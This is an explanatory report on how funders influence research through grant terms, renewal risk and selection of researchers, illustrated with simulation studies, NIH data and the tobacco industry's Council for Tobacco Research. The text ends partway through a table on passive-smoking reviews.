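# Funder influence and research independence in foundation-supported science

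## What is funder leverage, and what would independence from it mean?

Scientific research depends on governments, foundations, companies and individual donors to pay for salaries, equipment and data, mostly through grants. In the United States, the federal government pays the most. It provided $63.3 billion in 2024, half of all support for basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026). Philanthropy supported about $27.0 billion, or 21%. URA's *Research Policy Forum on Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026), a report from a consortium of universities, describes academics increasingly turning to foundations as federal grants get harder to win.

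Funder leverage is a funder's ability to change researchers' choices because they depend on its money, whether or not it uses that ability on purpose. Research independence is researchers' freedom to choose questions and methods, interpret data and publish without regard to the funder's wishes. The two conflict most visibly when a result is inconvenient, meaning that it hurts the funder's interests, strategy or stated beliefs. A drug company gets an inconvenient result when its drug fails in a trial, as does a charity when an evaluation shows that its flagship program helps nobody.

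### How a grant works

Researchers apply for funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in one of three rounds a year. Other scientists review the applications. The director of the relevant institute then decides which to fund, based on the reviews, staff advice, public health need and the balance of the institute's portfolio.

Foundations can work more closely with the people they fund. The Gates Foundation's *How we work* describes a process in which program officers, who manage grants, look for projects that fit their team's priorities. They may invite one organization to apply, sound out several, or publish an open call. A program officer reviews the proposal, sometimes with outside experts, and recommends changes before an executive makes the final decision. The foundation and the grantee then sign an agreement with targets, reporting milestones and a payment schedule. The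 program officer stays in touch until the final report, and occasionally a foundation employee joins the grantee's board.

Renewal risk is the chance that no further grant will follow when the current one ends. At NIH, a renewal application competes with all other applications and takes as much work as an initial one. Most philanthropic grant relationships continue from one year to the next, but a laboratory with salaries to pay cannot count on that.

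A researcher's exposure to funder leverage depends partly on the terms of the money. A project grant pays for one piece of work over a fixed period. Stanford Law School's *For Profit Grant Funding Guidance* (2025) describes such grants as "time-bound and mapped to certain activities, outputs, or outcomes." The guidance concerns grants to companies, where US tax rules push foundations toward this form; nonprofits can get looser terms. A project grant is a strict kind of earmarked funding, which is money that the recipient may spend only on purposes the donor names. A gift "for cancer research" is also earmarked, but gives the recipient far more choice. Unrestricted funding can go to any part of the recipient's mission, but it still carries renewal risk if it arrives one year at a time. A think tank that lives on a single donor's annual unrestricted gift may therefore control its budget but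 have very little freedom to displease the donor. An endowment removes most of that risk, because the recipient invests the capital and spends the income, though the original donor may have tied the capital to one subject.

### Four kinds of funder

A philanthropic foundation gives away private wealth, often from its own endowment, and answers to a board. Wayne State University's *Types of Foundations and Giving Programs* describes a company-funded foundation as an independent entity that may keep ties to the parent company. But such foundations rarely have an endowment and rely on the company's earnings, according to Inside Philanthropy's *What is a Corporate Foundation?*. The parent can therefore cut off its foundation's money without giving it any orders.

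When a company funds research directly, it contracts with a university or researcher instead of going through a separate body. It often has a product that the results could affect.

Unlike NIH, a government department that commissions research buys studies to inform its own policies, and sometimes to evaluate them, which gives ministers an interest in the findings and their timing. *Missing evidence*, a 2016 inquiry by the retired judge Stephen Sedley, found that the UK government spent around £2.5 billion a year on research for policy without knowing how many studies it had commissioned or which it had published. Many researchers see less danger when an independent panel picks the projects, a view that came up in the interviews for *Stakeholder views on publication bias in health services research*. Such a panel can be part of an intermediary, a body between funder and researcher that chooses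 projects and handles the money.

Most of the hard evidence on funder influence concerns companies and applies only partly to foundations. A drug company wants its drug to work, so researchers can sort thousands of trials by sponsor and compare the results. A foundation may instead favor a strategy or a theory of what causes poverty, and it is much harder to code a study as favorable or unfavorable to that. Foundations' internal records are also harder to obtain. Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, explained in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a workshop proceedings, that tobacco companies' plans for shaping scientific standards became public only because litigation forced the release of their internal documents. Few foundations have faced similar litigation.

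Companies and foundations also have different motives. A company can lose its market over a single finding, while a foundation mostly risks its reputation or a strategy it has spent years on. Some foundations have rules that make findings harder to suppress. The Gates Foundation, for example, requires grantees to share data and results openly. The industry evidence is therefore useful for identifying how money can distort research, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often or how much foundation money does so.

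### Where a funder can act

Bero and colleagues identified bias at four stages of research: setting the question, choosing the method, conducting the study and publishing it. For grants, it helps to make the choice of researcher a separate stage and to combine method and conduct. To illustrate each stage, suppose a foundation has spent ten years promoting cleaner cooking stoves in poor countries.

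Funder influence begins with the choice of research question. Suppose a foundation pays for twelve studies of how to persuade families to buy a stove and none of whether the stove prevents lung disease. All twelve may be excellent, but the health question remains unanswered. Bero cited a real case, an analysis which found that Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. More recently, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to a social media company. Those ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The pattern is consistent with a shift of attention from the product to its users, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues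 acknowledge that they cannot prove the money caused it.

The foundation also chooses the researcher. Suppose two teams apply to the stove foundation. One measures smoke in the kitchen for a day, which makes the stoves look good. The other wants to follow hospital admissions for five years. The foundation picks the first team, perhaps only because its study is cheaper.

With the team in place, the foundation can still shape design and analysis. Its program officer might suggest ending the follow-up at six months, just before the stoves tend to break. Such small technical choices can decide a result. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) compared studies by the social media company Meta and its academic partners. Research on Facebook's benefits for well-being accepted a p-value below 0.1, where a p-value is the probability of a result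 at least as extreme if there were no real effect. A collaboration on the 2020 US election corrected for the number of outcomes it tested. This raised the p-value for a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform from 0.015 to 0.076, and the researchers reported the fall as not significant. The correction is good practice, but the problem is applying a stricter standard to harms than to benefits.

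Finally, the stove foundation has leverage over publication through its contract's publication clause, which sets out who may review, delay or veto a paper. The trial finds no health benefit, and the foundation uses its review period to hold the paper back until after its annual donor conference. This is a suppression event, meaning an attempt by a funder to stop, delay or alter the reporting of a finding. Survey estimates of how common these events are vary a good deal by field. Bero described a real and more drastic case, in which a drug company's internal documents revealed a policy of publishing a trial only if it showed a statistically significant benefit.

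### Pressure, self-censorship and selection

The delayed stove paper involved deliberate pressure from someone at the foundation, and there may be an email to prove it.

Self-censorship needs no such act. A researcher who hopes for a second grant may drop a critical paragraph, or never propose the hospital study, because she guesses, perhaps wrongly, that the foundation would object. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) refers to a "chilling effect" caused by companies' power over individual careers, and the same logic applies to any funder whose goodwill matters. A milder form occurs without the researcher noticing. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts psychological studies in which even small favors create a pull to reciprocate. People with integrity can feel this pull too,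 which is why journals ask authors to declare any conflict of interest (a financial or personal tie that could bias their professional judgment) without accusing them of misconduct.

A funder can also influence a field without changing anyone's behavior, by choosing whom to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) gives the clearest account of this selection effect, using the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about these drugs. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to know whether patients on the drugs lived longer, which takes years and a lot of money to find out. Others, such as Joel Morganroth, counted irregular beats, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second group. Its members published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their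 method became the default even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large randomized trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had held the same views before the companies hired him, so their money did not corrupt him. But the companies canceled the contracts of another researcher, Robert Winkle, after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Holman and Bruner count this as selection, though a colleague could just as easily have seen it as a warning. Selection by a funder probably feeds self-censorship in this way.

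To rule out unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgment. Twenty researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and a drug, which succeeds with probability 0.45. Their methods vary, so the success rates they see are scattered around those true values, and some methods make the drug look better than no treatment. Each researcher tests the option they believe is better, shares data with their neighbors in a network and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies someone's method. The chance of copying researcher *k* is *E*ₖ / Σ*E*ₙ, where *E* is the number of trials a researcher runs per round and the sum covers all researchers. Those who run more trials are therefore more likely to have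 their methods copied.

A company then enters and pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin. This makes the community less likely to settle on the right answer, and more spending makes the problem worse. If all researchers use the same method, the effect vanishes because the company has no differences to select for. A simulation can only show that the mechanism works under its assumptions. But the conditions it needs (varied methods, rewards for productivity, and a funder who can choose whom to fund) exist in most fields, and the funder need not be a company. The usual remedies also don't prevent the effect. A guaranteed right to publish protects researchers from pressure but doesn't help those who never got the grant.

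### The right to choose a cause

Not every choice a funder makes breaches research independence. A malaria charity that funds malaria research and turns down cancer researchers has wronged no one, because nobody has a claim on a particular donor's money. Public bodies take the same view of their own budgets. European governments defined freedom of scientific research in the *Bonn Declaration on Freedom of Scientific Research* (Ministerial Conference on the European Research Area, 2020) to include the right to define research questions, choose methods and publish results openly. They also endorsed a balance between "bottom-up and top-down" research policy as consistent with that freedom, which means ministers may set priorities.

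A funder compromises research independence when it chooses the answer as well as the cause. A malaria charity that funds trials of bed nets and accepts whatever they find is within its rights. If it drops every team that reports disappointing results, it is using the same power of selection to buy a conclusion. The difficult cases lie between these two, and the twelve stove studies are one example. The foundation did not interfere with the studies, but none of those it chose to fund could have shown that the stoves do not work. Whether that does any damage depends on whether somebody else will pay for a study that could.

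Funding concentration, the degree to which an organization or field depends on one or a few funders, is therefore important. *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024) is the most detailed account for the United States. It used tax forms that nonprofits filed between 2010 and 2019 to identify 926,124 grants to institutions involved in science and higher education. The grants were worth $208 billion in total, and about $30 billion a year by the end of the period. The top 200 funders, 0.3% of the grantmakers, gave 66% of the money. The Gates Foundation alone gave more than $6.5 billion over the decade. Still, more than 7,000 funders gave at least $1 million each.

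The $30 billion includes money for purposes other than research, while the Science Philanthropy Alliance's $27.0 billion counts spending on research itself. Donors earmark only 30 to 40% of their gifts to universities for research. Much of the rest supports buildings, teaching and administration, and may also come with conditions. Shekhtman and colleagues could trace nearly $4 billion a year that funders had explicitly designated for research or health. Their data omit individual donors and the roughly one in five foundations that filed on paper.

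National totals are a poor guide to the leverage a given researcher faces. Harvard received money from 372 foundations in 2019, and no one foundation could easily threaten the university, but a laboratory there might still get most of its budget from one.

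## How can the prospect of renewal influence researchers whom nobody has threatened?

A laboratory that gets most of its budget from one foundation has a reason to avoid displeasing it, even if the foundation has never complained about a paper. The director only has to wonder how an inconvenient result would affect the next grant. A simple model can illustrate that calculation with invented numbers, though it does not estimate how researchers behave.

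### The decision to publish

Let *V* be the value in dollars that a team puts on publishing a result, *G* the size of the next grant, and Δ*p* the fall in the chance of renewal that the team expects if it publishes. The team publishes if

*V* > Δ*p* × *G*

*V* includes everything that makes the team want to publish, such as careers, a reputation for honesty and the belief that patients need to know. Nobody writes down a value for *V*, but if a director would risk losing one salary to publish a paper and would not risk closing the laboratory, *V* lies roughly between those two losses.

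Suppose an organization spends $12 million over three years, and its director thinks that publishing a paper that one of its funders dislikes would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 70%. If that funder supplies 75% of the budget, $9 million is at stake and the expected loss is 0.2 × $9 million, or $1.8 million. If it supplies 25%, $3 million is at stake and the expected loss is $0.6 million. A team that values publication at $1 million would publish only in the second case.

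Because Δ*p* is the fall that the team expects, the result is the same if the team has misjudged the funder.

The formula probably understates the pressure on the more dependent organization, because it counts every lost dollar equally. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH renewals arrived late. In the two years around the delay, they cut spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, and scientists with other grants were partly protected. A refusal would presumably do more harm than a delay, and a laboratory that has let its staff go cannot easily rehire them when money returns. But an organization that could replace half of a lost grant would halve its expected loss.

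### How long funders stay

The 90% starting odds in the example are realistic for an established grantee. In the US tax records that Shekhtman and colleagues analyzed, 69% of grant relationships repeated one year later, compared with 8% in a randomized version of the network. Donors who had given for two consecutive years had an over 80% chance of giving again, rising to nearly 90% after seven years. Relationships involving traditional science funders and research-specific money were slightly less stable at first, with 64% repeating after a year, but the long ones also reached 90%. The median change in grant size was close to zero, even after seven years.

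A stable relationship with a foundation gives a grantee more to lose, even though a foundation that has given every year for seven years seems unlikely to leave over one awkward paper. Suppose the chance of continuing stays constant at *p* each year. A grantee that wins next year's grant can then expect 1/(1 − *p*) yearly grants in total, counting that one. That is about three for a newer grantee with a *p* of 69%, and ten for a long-standing one with a *p* of 90%. If a paper cuts only next year's chance by 20 percentage points, the newer grantee therefore loses about 0.6 of a yearly grant in expectation, and the long-standing one loses two.

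I wouldn't rely heavily on either reading, because the tax records contain no information about Δ*p*. A 90% renewal rate is consistent both with funders who forgive criticism and with grantees who never offer any. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing renewal rates after welcome and unwelcome results. The rate may also rise from 69% to 90% because poor matches end early, even if no individual relationship becomes more secure. Because the records cover whole institutions, a foundation that stops funding one laboratory at a university and starts funding another counts as a repeat donor. The odds of renewal for a given laboratory are therefore probably lower.

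### Why more funders may not mean less leverage

An organization can partly protect itself by finding more funders. Suppose the $12 million organization has three, each supplying 25% of its budget. A paper that annoys one of them has an expected cost of $0.6 million, but if it annoys all three, the expected cost is $1.8 million, the same as when one funder supplied 75%. Having three funders still helps if they decide separately, because the chance of losing all of them at once is then 0.3³, or under 3%, compared with a 30% chance of losing a single large funder. That advantage shrinks if the funders talk to each other or follow each other's lead.

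American science funders tend to cluster. Shekhtman and colleagues found that two funders who share one recipient have a 4.5% chance of sharing another. That is 135 times higher than expected from the density of the network, which is the share of all possible funder-recipient pairs that have a grant (0.03%). This comparison overstates the clustering, because large foundations give to many institutions and famous universities receive from many foundations, so a good deal of overlap would arise anyway. Pairs of funders with two recipients in common were 2.4 times as frequent as in a random network that preserved how many grants each organization gave or received. Part of the remaining pattern is geographic, since two funders in the same state were 3.9 times as likely to share a recipient as two in different states. Of the 284 foundations that gave to MIT in 2019, 113 also gave to its neighbor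 Harvard.

How much this weakens diversification depends on why funders cluster. Shekhtman and colleagues suggest that they may have similar priorities, move in the same social and professional circles, or give to institutions that are good at raising money. Funders with similar priorities are likely to dislike the same results, and funders in the same circles will hear about them from each other. If a good fundraising office attracted them, there is no particular reason to expect them to react alike. The tax records show that funders arrive together more often than chance would predict, but not that they leave together over a paper. Still, an organization that wants protection should care about whether its funders disagree with each other, as well as how many it has, because three foundations committed to the same theory of poverty give little protection to a team that has refuted it.

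### A biased field without a corrupted scientist

In Holman and Bruner's simulation of heart drug research, researchers could not consider how the funder would react, but the field still became biased. This happened because the company paid for extra trials by researchers whose methods made its drug look good, and newcomers tended to copy whoever ran the most trials.

In the simulation, researchers start with a capacity of 50 to 100 trials per round. The company adds 20 or 100 more, depending on the version, for anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate more than 0.03 above its true value. In each round there is a 2% chance that a newcomer replaces someone. Suppose all 20 researchers run 75 trials and the company pays five of them to run 100 more each. If an unfunded researcher then leaves, the newcomer has a 45% chance of copying one of the five, because they run 875 of the remaining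 1,925 trials. Without the company, the chance would be 5 in 19, or 26%. After enough departures, the company's preferred method can dominate the field without any researcher having switched to it.

Adding a neutral funder can make this worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. A researcher who can run 60 trials on her own doesn't qualify, but she does if the company funds 20 more. The agency therefore gives disproportionately to the researchers the company picked. Its money improved the field's accuracy only when it left company-funded trials out when judging productivity. Something similar may have happened with the heart drugs, since many of the industry-funded researchers also held NIH grants.

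The simulation makes the strong assumptions that researchers treat all data as equally good evidence, whatever method produced it, and that no one ever drops a bad method. Real scientists constantly argue about methods. Such an argument led to the trial that exposed the heart drugs, and many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in it. The simulation also has no regulator. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit this kind of selection by reducing the variety of methods a company can choose from. A foundation that funds research on schools or cooking stoves usually faces no equivalent rules.

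Another weak point is the assumption that the company knows exactly how biased each researcher's method is, which even the researchers don't know. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) describes a version of the model in which the funder starts without this knowledge. It keeps a score for each of 100 scientists, raising it when a funded study comes out favorably and lowering it when one doesn't. It makes half its choices at random so that it keeps learning. Over 400 rounds, this funder often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when their methods varied enough, it led them to the false conclusion. Adding a second funder that picked scientists at random weakened the effect, but the scientists still took longer to agree than with random funding alone, and sometimes never did.

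In a case close to ordinary grant renewal, the funder gives more money to researchers whose last result it liked and less to those whose last result it didn't. A researcher who worries about renewal may hold back a paper the funder would dislike. One who doesn't worry publishes it, loses the grant and then has less influence on the field. Either way, this habit biases the field toward results the funder likes.

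Publicity can add to the bias. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes a feedback effect in which selective funding increases the number of favorable results, and a company or its allies then circulate only those results.

It is hard to test for selection in a real field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that systematic reviews by researchers with soda industry money are much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity, and that this does not imply dubious ethics. The same pattern would appear whether the industry chose sympathetic reviewers or its money made skeptical ones less critical. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each of 1,210 authors received funding from or collaborated with each company. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total, which is less striking given that only 21% of authors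 had any detected tie. Authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a tie, and papers with ties got about twice the attention of independent ones. The simulation would predict this if company support makes researchers productive and influential, but it would also happen if companies sought out scientists who were already prominent.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

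A funder who wants more work on a topic can persuade researchers to switch to it or find researchers already working on it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to estimate the cost of persuading them. Scientists usually propose their own topics to NIH, but the agency also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as pediatric brain tumors.

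Myers used an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine to measure how similar each call was to each scientist's previous work. The algorithm scores two texts as similar if they share many terms, especially rare ones. Of about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, roughly one in 1,800 led to an application. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on similarity and on the money available, adjusting for how much competition a scientist could expect. If more money makes up for less similarity, the extra money needed to offset a given drop in similarity is the price of changing direction.

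A scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work, which is a modest shift. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. One standard deviation further away is a DNA vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. Most people outside virology would struggle to see these as different topics.

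Similarity to a call also influenced who applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. This is partly because single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000 and specialized training takes years.

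Winning a targeted grant temporarily changes what scientists study. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers's 2019 summary of the research, describes a comparison of applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

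These estimates may not apply directly to foundations. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and scientists may have neglected those subjects because they find them unappealing. In that case, part of the money needed to attract scientists compensates them for working on a dull topic. A foundation that invites a single applicant can also offer a nearly certain grant, so it could give that applicant the same expected gain with a smaller budget. And the method relies on past publications, so it reveals little about students, who have not yet spent years in a specialty and may be much cheaper to steer.

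Even so, if established scientists are this expensive to redirect, funders probably influence what a field studies more by choosing whom to fund than by persuading researchers to change topics. The foundation that promotes cooking stoves would have to pay a lung specialist a great deal to take up research on marketing, and the specialist would probably return to lung research within five years. The foundation can instead give a normal-sized grant to someone who already studies marketing.

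Unlike changing topics, holding back a finished paper takes no new equipment or training. A team that has found that the stoves don't prevent lung disease can keep its topic and staff and never get around to submitting the paper. The high cost of changing topics doesn't discourage this, so the risk of losing renewal may matter most once a team has an inconvenient result.

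## What did tobacco money do to the research it paid for?

US cigarette companies funded outside scientists for more than forty years, while other scientists were establishing that cigarettes kill. Lawsuits later exposed the companies' private files, so we can compare what the researchers did with what the companies wanted. Many of the researchers were free to publish whatever they found, and the companies had reasons to prefer that.

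### A research council recommended by a public relations firm

Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 and more than 3,000 in 1950, according to *Written Direct*, the historian Allan Brandt's testimony in the US government's case against the tobacco industry. Lung cancer rose too, after a delay. In 1950, the medical student Ernst Wynder and the surgeon Evarts Graham, a heavy smoker who had doubted the link, reported on 684 lung cancer patients and concluded that heavy cigarette smoking was probably an important cause. Richard Doll and Bradford Hill came to a similar conclusion in Britain.

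In 1954, the heads of the biggest US cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), with John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill had convinced the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, 2024). The companies announced the committee in 448 newspapers. They promised research into "all phases of tobacco use and health," with a panel of experts "disinterested in the cigarette industry" to screen the proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding*.

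Hill & Knowlton's memos from 1953 and 1954 give a different purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Defends Tobacco Research Group* quotes one that describes the "underlying purpose" of any activity at that stage as "reassurance of the public." The firm wanted the word "research" in the committee's name, a nationally respected director, and advisers "whose integrity is beyond question." This last recommendation helps explain much of what followed, because only respected advisers could reassure the public, and they would not have stayed long if the companies had dictated their conclusions.

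The tobacco committee could also learn from the sugar industry, which had founded its own research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute* notes that the committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

### The ordinary grants

CTR was an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. Harmon McAllister, its last scientific director, described the process under oath in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. Scientists applied for grants, and a Scientific Advisory Board rated and ranked the applications. The scientific director decided which to fund and how much to give, based on the board's advice. One board member, Michael Brennan, was a cancer specialist who headed the Michigan Cancer Foundation. By 1994, CTR had awarded more than $220 million to over 1,380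 projects, or about $160,000 each.

McAllister was testifying for the companies, and the dissolved council was still paying him as a consultant. But private company papers support part of his account. In 1977, Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, learned that CTR had paid for tests of whether condensed tobacco smoke caused tumors in mice. He wrote that he was "somewhat jarred." A top lawyer at R.J. Reynolds also found it incongruous, and an outside lawyer who worked closely with the council had not known about the tests. The lawyers' surprise suggests that the companies did not control every grant.

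A 1978 memo by Pepples helps explain why the companies put up with this. A cigarette maker needed to keep up with the science but had to avoid discovering harm in its own laboratory, because such a result could become "the smoking pistol in a lawsuit." He saw value in having CTR work in a "non-directed and independent fashion" instead. That independence gave the companies some protection, but Pepples worried that a court or a congressional hearing might still hold the mouse tests against the industry.

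The companies also benefited simply from having research under way. According to the Minnesota Daily, a Philip Morris executive wrote that the industry had to keep paying for research to show that it did not consider the case against smoking "closed." In 1974, the research director of Lorillard, another tobacco company, acknowledged that the industry had chosen its joint research programs for purposes such as public relations and its position in litigation. A 1972 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described a long-running strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it," which included encouraging "objective scientific research." SourceWatch, a wiki on corporate influence, reproduces the passage from a later court opinion.

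Suppose a biochemist wins a Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) grant to study how tumor cells make proteins. She designs the study, publishes everything and never hears from a tobacco company. The industry can still cite her grant as evidence that it is searching for the causes of cancer and that scientists have not found them yet. The drug company in Holman and Bruner's simulation needed researchers whose methods produced favorable results, but the cigarette companies needed only research that left the question open. Such research is much easier to find and requires no pressure on anyone.

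It is harder to say how much tobacco money distorted the science itself. Critics argued that CTR's grants had little to do with smoking, and McAllister responded to them at length in testimony. If a biochemist with a CTR grant would have done the same study with NIH money, the grant changed nothing in her field, and the damage was to the public's understanding of smoking. If she would otherwise have studied smokers' lungs, science lost that research too. The files are much better evidence of why the companies paid than of what the grantees would have done without the money.

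Some scientists close to the council thought the source of the money didn't matter. *When Researchers Accept Funding From the Tobacco Industry* recounts a joke told by Sato, a member of the council's advisory board, about a man with a machine in his basement that turns dirty money into clean money. Sato thought the important thing was how researchers used the money. That is a reasonable defense of the studies, but it overlooks what the companies gained by paying for them.

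### The lawyers' special projects

Some CTR money bypassed the advisory board. During the 1970s and 1980s, top lawyers at the major cigarette companies awarded "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organizations. Two outside law firms proposed researchers to them by letter. Pepples explained in 1978 that the industry had designed special projects to find scientists and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits or in a legislative forum."

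CTR rejected an application for an ordinary grant from Henry Rothschild, a researcher at Louisiana State University, in 1981. Industry lawyers then gave him special project money to study genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. Rothschild told the Los Angeles Times that he did not think anyone had restricted what he could find and that there had been "no quid pro quo." He had already co-written an article in 1978 that called doctors' advice to give up cigarettes completely dubious, so the industry's influence lay almost entirely in selecting him, and its lawyers had little reason to restrict his work.

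*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis of leaked Brown & Williamson papers and related documents, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. That conclusion fits the special projects better than the advisory board's grants, some of which surprised the lawyers. The analysis also found that the industry used the results to influence policymakers, sometimes secretly. In 1980, for example, opponents of a California smoking control measure issued a paper that quoted several special project recipients as debunking the dangers of secondhand smoke. The paper did not mention that the industry had funded those recipients.

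James Glenn, CTR's chairman, defended the council before a House subcommittee in 1994. He testified that independent scientists did the work, that the public could see the results, and that the council did not consider whether research would be favorable. "Industry exercises no control," he said. Henry Waxman, the subcommittee's chairman, then questioned him about the special projects, which newspapers had reported that morning. Glenn admitted that CTR had bypassed its advisory board to award grants that industry lawyers requested, saying it did so because it had expertise in administering grants. Waxman also released the Hill & Knowlton memos and called the council "public relations masquerading as science." Glenn also testified that he did not believe smoking caused cancer.

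Glenn's defense was partly true of the ordinary grants but false of the special projects. The special projects also benefited from the respectability of the council's ordinary program, because a scientist with a special project grant could say the council funded him, and few outsiders would have known that no scientific panel had chosen him.

### The Framingham Heart Study

The clearest case of CTR using a research team's need for money involved the Framingham Heart Study, one of the most important studies in medicine. According to Boston University's *Exercise, Eat Well, Don't Smoke*, the US government recruited 5,209 residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1948, aged 28 to 62 and with no known heart disease. Researchers then examined them repeatedly to see who became ill and why.

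The government had planned for the study to last 20 years and wanted to close it as that point approached. UCSF's *Tobacco industry funding delayed data on heart study*, a summary of research by Janine Cataldo, Lisa Bero and Ruth Malone, reports that in 1970 the American Medical Association ended its funding and a committee of the National Heart Institute, the study's main government backer, recommended stopping the clinical examinations. Such a study cannot easily pause, because participants keep aging, moving away and dying. Thomas Dawber, who had led the study until 1966, raised $500,000 from private sources to keep it going, according to The Independent. CTR was one of the study's funders in this period.

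The council wanted full access to the Framingham data. It planned to have Carl Seltzer, a Harvard researcher and longtime industry consultant, reanalyze them to suggest that "constitutional" factors explained most of the illness and death that others blamed on tobacco. On this view, smokers already differed from nonsmokers in ways that made them more likely to fall ill, so quitting would do them little good. Seltzer also regularly received special project money. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Got Funds From Tobacco Council* reports that he received up to $70,000 a year for projects. In 1979, he toured Australia, where the press widely quoted his view that smoking does not cause heart disease. An industry law firm passed on reports that the trip had been a great success.

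Giving data to a skeptic is normally good for science, since a sound result should survive the scrutiny, but here the funder had chosen both the skeptic and the conclusion in advance. CTR later ended its support for Framingham's principal investigator, who had disagreed with Seltzer. Other grantees worried about renewal could infer that disagreement might put their own funding at risk.

Cataldo said that the industry's critiques of Framingham, in major medical journals and the media, created confusion about smoking and heart disease for several years. UCSF went further in its summary, saying that tobacco funding delayed the study's findings about smoking. That claim does not fit the dates well, because Braun and colleagues note that Framingham had linked cigarettes to heart disease in the 1960s, before CTR's money arrived. The industry probably prolonged the argument over a finding that had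 already been made.

CTR's leverage over the study was also short-lived. The government resumed its funding, and Boston University and the heart institute have run Framingham together since 1971. CTR gained access to a famous dataset with a modest sum because it offered the money when the usual funders were leaving.

### Homburger and Huber

The story of Freddy Homburger, a tobacco-funded scientist whose laboratory exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke, is well known but hard to confirm. SourceWatch's *Freddy Homburger* alleges that CTR insisted on redesigning the smoking machine after half the animals developed cancer, and that Homburger eventually lost his funding. The allegation deserves caution because SourceWatch is a wiki with a clear point of view. The cancer finding did become public. Bernfeld, Homburger and colleagues (1979) reported in *Cigarette Smoke Inhalation Studies in Inbred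 Syrian Golden Hamsters* that 47.4% of the animals in a susceptible strain developed cancer of the larynx after 59 to 80 weeks of smoke exposure.

Gary Huber, a chest physician, led a Harvard project on emphysema in the 1970s, funded by the cigarette companies. In Frontline's *Dr. Gary Huber*, he recalled that his team published its results openly and had an independent oversight committee. He also said that the team worked for years to produce emphysema in animals, only to learn some 25 years later that industry scientists had done so before the project began. If that is accurate, freedom to publish did not protect the team from wasting years on a question its funder had already answered. But this is Huber's own account, given after he became a witness against the industry.

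### Who wrote that secondhand smoke was harmless?

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, tried to measure how closely industry ties tracked scientists' conclusions, something individual cases cannot show. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers and found 106 review articles, which summarize other studies, on the health effects of breathing other people's smoke. The reviews dated from 1980 to 1995. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if he or she was known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

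Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and affiliated authors wrote 29 of those. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* adds that these 29 were 94% of all the reviews by affiliated authors, which implies the following split:

| Authors | Found no harm | Found harm or did not rule it out | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 29 | 2 | 94% |
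| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 13% |

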